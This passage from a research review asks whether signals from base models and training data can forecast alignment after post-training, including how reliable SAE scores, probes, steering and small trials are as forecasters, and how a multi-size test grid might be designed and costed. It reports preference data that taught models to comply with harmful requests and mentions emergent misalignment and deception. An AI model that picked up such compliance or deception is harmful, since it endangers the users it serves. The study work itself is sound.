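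The predictions also depend heavily on the strength, *α*. For one dataset, the true rate of unsafe answers was 44.9%. The predicted rate was 46.9% at a strength of 1, 52.1% at 2, and 1.1% at 3, where the model's output had broken down. Wang and colleagues reported the best result over a range of strengths, but a developer making a real forecast would have to choose the strength in advance. In their comparisons, the method took 10% to 27% as much GPU time as fine-tuning.

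A developer could in principle run this test on every candidate base model with the planned post-training data. The published figures allow only one comparison between models, and it is discouraging. On the panda data, the method predicted 25.8% for Qwen3-14B and 23.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the actual rates were 30.0% and 63.4%. All three models in the study had already been through post-training.

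*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The paper's SAE-based transferability score (STS) forecasts in two steps which subjects a fine-tune will affect.

The first step puts a few worked examples from the fine-tuning data into the prompt and finds the 100 features that change most. This is a stand-in for training, and a fairly good one: 57 of the 100 features were also among the 100 that changed most after real SFT on mathematics problems. The second step measures how strongly those features respond to each test subject. If *S* is the set of 100 features and h_j(x) is the activation of feature *j* on question *x*, the score for a subject is

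STS = average over x of Σ_{j∈S} [h_j(x with examples) − h_j(x)]²,

where the examples now come from the test subject.

The score's correlation with the size of the change in accuracy was above 0.7 for mathematics, code and health data. The researchers calculated the mathematics correlations on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to inflate a correlation. The score predicts the size of a change but not its direction. It worked poorly for RL because the examples in the prompt were a worse guide to which features RL would change.

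These correlations compare subjects within one instruction-tuned model. The score would be hard to compare across base models, since each model needs its own SAE with its own features and scale. The data may matter more than the model here too. After the same mathematics fine-tune, engineering dropped the most in all three models tested, by 9% to 12%.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

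Preference pairs are easier to analyse, because the difference between the chosen and rejected answers indicates what DPO will reward. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) measured which SAE features are more active in Dolci's chosen answers than in the rejected ones, then ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B and checked which features became more active in the model's writing. The predictions from the data explained 90% of the variation between groups of features, but 58% when they were made for particular kinds of prompt.

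Their analysis also showed that Dolci contained pairs rewarding compliance with unsafe requests. DPO on this data made all four models they tested, two Llama and two Olmo models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, refuse fewer harmful requests. A harmful dataset can therefore push quite different models in the same direction. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, reports that in the same project, preference training also made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Someone choosing which behaviours to test in a base model would be unlikely to think of this one.

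Changing the data while keeping the model fixed gives more direct evidence of the data's influence. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples responsible reduced this behaviour by 63%, and swapping their chosen and rejected answers reduced it by 78%. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT has the largest influence on the values that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models express, and quickly brings their views into line with the training data.

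Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tried to predict changes in values from the data and the model together. A value here is a consideration that affects how a model answers, such as "trauma responsiveness" or "luxury", and the study ranked 265 of them using nearly 44,000 questions. Olmo-3 7B put more weight on safety-related values after SFT and less after DPO. For a value with direction *v* in the model's activations, the predicted change from DPO is

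(1/n) Σ [h(chosen answer) − h(rejected answer)] · v.

The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741. However, most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often, which moved many values at once, so the method may have detected one broad shift rather than hundreds of separate ones. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the work, calls the overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

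The longer account also compares activations with text embeddings, which represent the meaning of the data without using the model. Embeddings gave better predictions for SFT, and activations for DPO. For a dataset of buggy code, embeddings failed to predict the loss of safety-related values, while activations had moderate success. So the text alone is enough to make forecasts for some data, but other forecasts need to include how the model represents the data.

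The method failed most clearly on the harmlessness half of Anthropic-HH. The chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that DPO would make Olmo safer, but DPO made it less safe. According to the study, this happened because even the chosen answers were much less safe than the ones Olmo would have given on its own after SFT. If so, a model that started out less safe than the chosen answers might have improved on the same data.

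If so, neither the data nor the model has a fixed effect that a developer could measure separately. Developers might get a better signal by comparing the planned training answers with each candidate model's own answers to the same prompts. Base models would first need a short instruction fine-tune, as in the small trials.

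## Checking a signal across data mixtures and scales

A developer needs a signal that works on base models that weren't used to develop it, including larger models and models trained on different data. No published study appears to have tested this for alignment. Researchers have run a similar test for capabilities, by checking whether small models can be used to predict which pretraining corpus will produce the best large model.

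### Using small models to choose a corpus

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, pretrained 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora include C4, FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and versions of one large corpus with the code or the Reddit posts removed. For each corpus, they averaged the benchmark scores of its three largest models and treated the result as the truth. They then counted how often smaller models picked the better of two corpora:

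decision accuracy = (1/|P|) Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)],

where *P* is the set of all pairs of corpora, ŷ is the predicted score and *y* the actual one. Guessing gives 50%. This pairwise accuracy suits a developer's problem better than a correlation does, because each term is a choice between two candidates.

Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs. Each small model takes about 2% of the compute of a large one. Eight methods that extrapolated a curve through several model sizes did no better for the same compute, although a curve can in principle account for changes in the ranking as models grow.

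Accuracy varied a lot by task. Very small models could predict the best corpus for easy science questions, but for one set of yes-or-no reading questions, it took at least partly trained 1-billion-parameter models to beat guessing. Small models solve so few programming problems that their scores can't rank corpora. When Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer instead, decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. Alignment tests have a similar problem when small models rarely misbehave, so the probability of a misaligned answer may be a better measure than a count.

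The experiment shows that a ranking of corpora can carry over from small models to larger ones. An alignment signal also has to still hold after post-training, which none of these models went through.

### Noise between training runs

At 1 billion parameters, changing only the seed produced a standard deviation in scores of up to 2 points for some corpora. This noise limits how accurately any signal can predict which of two mixtures will score higher. Suppose the mixtures' true alignment outcomes have a standard deviation of 3 points, seed noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and both are normally distributed. A perfect signal would then match only 81% of comparisons between single runs, and 88% of comparisons between averages of three runs.

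In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied this noise by extending Pythia, an older family of open models, to ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same corpus, and the seed changed only the initial weights and the makeup of the training batches. Results were mostly stable, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in their loss and ended up performing much worse than the others. An experiment with one run per mixture could mistake such a failure for an effect of the data. Statistics of the weights identified the two bad runs, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

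Gender bias scores, the study's closest equivalent to an alignment outcome, varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the bias benchmarks are unreliable, which would also be a problem for a forecast.

They also trained probes for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and followed the results through training. The curves for different model sizes had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that a probe result carries over from small models to large ones, because each curve joins the results for all seven tasks at many checkpoints. Much of the correlation could come from some tasks being easier than others and from models improving as they train. The correlations also don't show that a mixture with a high probe score in a small model would have one in a large model, and the study used only one corpus.

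### What 13 or 16 models can establish

The best-known correlations in research on alignability and post-training potential come from far fewer models. A standard way to find the uncertainty of a correlation *r* over *n* models is to convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert back.

| Correlation | Models | 95% interval | Interval if only about half the models were independent |
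|---|---|---|---|
| Size and EM susceptibility (Schreiber and Goldstein), 0.67 | 13 | 0.19 to 0.89 | −0.17 to 0.95 |
| RuDE and AdvancedIF (Li and colleagues), 0.91 | 16 | 0.75 to 0.97 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| RuDE and WritingBench (Li and colleagues), 0.62 | 16 | 0.18 to 0.85 | −0.15 to 0.92 |

The last column matters because the formula assumes independent models. Models from one family share much of their data, architecture and post-training, so a fourth Qwen model adds less information than a first model from a new developer. Nobody knows how many independent models these samples are equivalent to, and half is only an illustration, but the true intervals are certainly wider than those in the third column. One of the 13 sizes, GPT-4o's 200 billion parameters, is an outside estimate.

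Repeated runs of one model also don't count as separate models. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and its later change, with a p-value of 0.002. That p-value is consistent with 24 data points, which is what 12 models with two seeds each would give. With the same correlation but one point per model, the p-value would be about 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from −0.87 to −0.04.

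Counting pairs can create the same false confidence because the pairs overlap. Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, but each corpus appears in 24 of them. For a signal with no predictive value, decision accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 points with 25 corpora, 11 with 12 and 18 with six. To be distinguishable from guessing, a signal would need to score roughly 64% with 25 corpora, 72% with 12 and 85% with six.

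### How size can create a correlation

A signal can look strong across a range of model sizes and still mislead a developer who is choosing among models of one size. In this invented example, a developer trains models on three data mixtures at three sizes, and a higher signal is supposed to mean a better-aligned model. Each cell gives the signal, then the misbehaviour rate after post-training.

| Parameters | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mixture C |
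|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.60, 28% | 0.62, 30% | 0.64, 32% |
| 4 billion | 0.70, 18% | 0.72, 20% | 0.74, 22% |
| 16 billion | 0.80, 8% | 0.82, 10% | 0.84, 12% |

Over all nine models, the signal's correlation with misbehaviour is −0.92, and it ranks 27 of 36 pairs correctly, but all 27 compare models of different sizes. It ranks every pair of same-size models incorrectly, so a developer using it to choose a mixture would pick C, the worst of the three. Sorting the models by size and ordering those of the same size at random would rank about 31 or 32 pairs correctly.

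Partial correlation can reveal the problem. Controlling for the logarithm of size changes the correlation in this example from −0.92 to +1, meaning that at a fixed size, a higher signal always goes with more misbehaviour. On real data, the method needs variation in the signal that size doesn't explain. RuDE's HealthBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with parameter count, so only about 12% of the variation in their ranks was independent of size. With 16 models, a partial correlation must also exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant. Training several models of the same size is better than correcting for size afterwards.

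Large differences in data can mislead in the same way as differences in size. Ranking Tice and colleagues' 11 models by their base rates gives the same order as ranking them by their final rates with the helpful, honest and harmless system prompt for 45 of the 55 pairs (82%). Among the six models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, the two rankings agree on only 7 of the 15 pairs.

A developer who checked only whether the training data included these documents would correctly judge all 30 pairs that differ in this respect. Guessing at random on the other 25 would bring the average to 42.5 correct pairs out of 55. The base rate therefore got two or three more pairs right than the developer could have expected without it. With only six similar models, a score of 7 out of 15 is too noisy to show that the base rate is useless for fine distinctions.

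### Designing the test for alignment

A convincing test would start with a grid of base models, such as 12 data mixtures at three sizes with three seeds each. Some mixtures should differ only slightly, for example in their share of toxic text, because developers often have to choose between similar candidates. Each base model would go through two fixed post-training recipes, starting from a fresh copy each time. The first could use SFT and DPO, and the second could add RL. A signal that worked under only one recipe could be useful, but only to developers who use a similar one.

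Forecasts can sometimes carry over to a new task. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to predict results on one fine-tuning task and applied it to another. Its accuracy was within five points of that of a classifier trained on the second task. Both tasks used SFT and measured capability, so carrying a forecast over from DPO to RL would be harder.

The researchers should define the signal before post-training the models. For a probe, they need to choose the texts, the layer and the measure of separation. For steering, they also need to choose the range of strengths and the limit on lost capability. They should choose the outcome and the analysis in advance too, because Wen and colleagues showed that trying many layers can produce impressive correlations even from random numbers.

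Researchers should hold out the largest models and some whole mixtures for testing. If one seed of a mixture were in the training set and another in the test set, a forecaster could do well by recognising the mixture. A similar leak can occur when the same model appears in both training and test pairs, so Zeng and colleagues divided their 50 models into training and test groups before forming pairs.

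AlignmentForecastBench shows why the largest models should be held out. Chen and colleagues compared their logistic regression with more flexible methods. On a validation set with new datasets but only weaker models, the flexible methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the regression. When both the datasets were new and the models were stronger, the flexible methods fell to between 0.74 and 0.77, while the regression scored 0.79. Selecting a method by its results on weaker models would therefore have favoured one that did worse on stronger models. Chen and colleagues avoided this by leaving out one training model at a time, which favoured the regression.

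Results can also depend on which models and datasets are held out. Across 200 random splits, the regression's AUROC mostly fell between 0.71 and 0.90. The main split still had one small leak, because a held-out health dataset was among the data used to set the thresholds for failure. Recalculating the thresholds without it changed 8 of 426 labels and barely affected the AUROC.

With a 12-mixture grid, holding out four mixtures leaves only six pairs to compare at the largest size, too few to judge a signal. The researchers could instead leave out each mixture in turn and predict its outcome with a rule fitted to smaller models trained on the other 11. If the signal needs no fitting, as when mixtures are simply ranked by steering efficiency, the researchers can use all 66 pairs at the largest size.

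Finally, the signal has to beat predictors that take almost no work, such as parameter count, pretraining loss, average benchmark score and the share of relevant text in the mixture. Chen and colleagues found that predicting from how often each kind of failure emerged in other models gave an AUROC of 0.713, higher than the score of any of the 17 frontier language models they tested as forecasters. The same predictor could do no better than chance within one kind of failure. Even RuDE's best result, on AdvancedIF, was no better than perplexity's.

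A signal would pass if it beat the best simple predictor by more than sampling error, on unseen mixtures at the largest size, under both recipes.

### What each signal has been tested over

The table shows what researchers have varied while measuring each signal. A dagger (†) marks comparisons of the signal with an alignment outcome after the base models received the same training. An empty cell does not mean that the signal failed there or that nobody has tried it.

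| Signal | Concepts or behaviours | Checkpoints | Mixtures | Sizes | Families | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's own answers | Failures with higher starting rates emerged more often (Chen and colleagues) | Misleading prompts separated two extreme checkpoints (Wen and colleagues)† | 45 of 55 pairs correct (Tice and colleagues)† | | AUROC of 0.41 on five models that were already post-trained (Chen and colleagues) | Least toxic base model was the most toxic after both SFT and DPO (4chan experiment)† |
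| Choosing the better answer (RuDE) | | | | 4 billion to a trillion parameters, with no control for size (Li and colleagues) | Correlations of 0.62 to 0.91 with vendors' own models (Li and colleagues) | |
| Probe separability | Correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | Accuracy levelled off early (Reblitz-Richardson) | Cleanest of four models was safest with SafeBeam only (Sam and colleagues)† | Effect of filtering on probes shrank with size (Rathi and Radford) | Strength varied among seven models (*Tracing Moral Foundations*) | |
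| Steering efficiency | Humour was harder to steer than other traits (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | Anger became steerable 68% of the way through one run (She and colleagues) | Best mixture was at or near the best after DPO (4chan experiment)† | No significant trend from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (Wu and colleagues) | Effects of 7 to 21 at similar sizes (Wu and colleagues) | Same mixture was also near the best after SFT (4chan experiment)† |
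| Small fine-tuning trials | | Extra pretraining lowered fine-tuned scores at 1 billion parameters (Springer and colleagues) | Smallest trial picked the better of two models (Anthropic)† | No such decline at 7 billion parameters (Springer and colleagues) | | Near-tie on refusal after SFT became a clear gap after DPO (Lu and colleagues)† |
| EM susceptibility | Models with equal overall rates differed on deception (Domingues and colleagues) | | No obvious difference among four models (Tice and colleagues)† | Correlation of 0.67 over 13 models (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Eight models kept a similar order across flawed datasets (Domingues and colleagues) | |

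No daggers appear under sizes or families, so each comparison of a signal with an alignment outcome uses models of a single size and architecture. Most comparisons include only a few mixtures.

### Open models and the cost of a full test

Existing open models could support parts of this test without any new pretraining:

| Open models | What they vary | What is missing | Post-training runs needed |
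|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Wal and colleagues' Pythia runs | Ten seeds at each of five sizes | A second corpus, and models above 410 million parameters | 20, for ten seeds at the largest size under two recipes |
| Tice and colleagues' models | 11 mixtures of text about AI | Other sizes and seeds | 11, for a second recipe |
| Magnusson and colleagues' models | 25 corpora, 14 sizes, three seeds | Deliberate differences in alignment-related text, and models above 1 billion parameters | 250, for three sizes under two recipes |

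The figure of 250 counts all 75 models with 1 billion parameters and 25 models at each of two smaller sizes. Below 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues trained only one seed to completion and stopped the other two a quarter of the way through. Models this small are unlikely to show much about deception or power-seeking, but they could show whether a signal predicts toxicity or refusal. The original Pythia family reaches 12 billion parameters, but its models were trained on only two versions of one corpus, with and without duplicate documents.

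The 11 models from Tice and colleagues are the best match for testing a signal of alignment because their training data was deliberately varied to affect it. Adding two more seeds for each of the four main mixtures would take eight more runs and about 160,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $280,000 at the researchers' price of $1.75 per GPU-hour.

The full grid of 12 mixtures, three sizes and three seeds would need 108 pretraining runs and 216 post-training runs. If the largest models were the size of Tice and colleagues' and each smaller size had a quarter as many parameters as the next size up, the total would be roughly 770,000 GPU-hours, or $1.3 million at the same price. That is slightly less than the 820,000 GPU-hours that Magnusson and colleagues used. The 36 largest models would account for nearly all of it, because compute grows with the square of size when the ratio of tokens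 to parameters is fixed. The estimate includes one round of SFT and DPO but not the second recipe, which could add a great deal if it involved long RL.

Varying only the midtraining data would take much less compute. At the largest size, all 12 mixtures could share three pretraining runs, one per seed, which would cut the total for that size from 720,000 GPU-hours to about 120,000. However, this test could not show whether a signal works for differences that begin early in pretraining.

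The 20 post-training runs on the Pythia seeds would be a sensible place to start. They would show how much an alignment outcome varies when only the pretraining seed changes, and so whether three seeds per mixture are enough for the larger grid.
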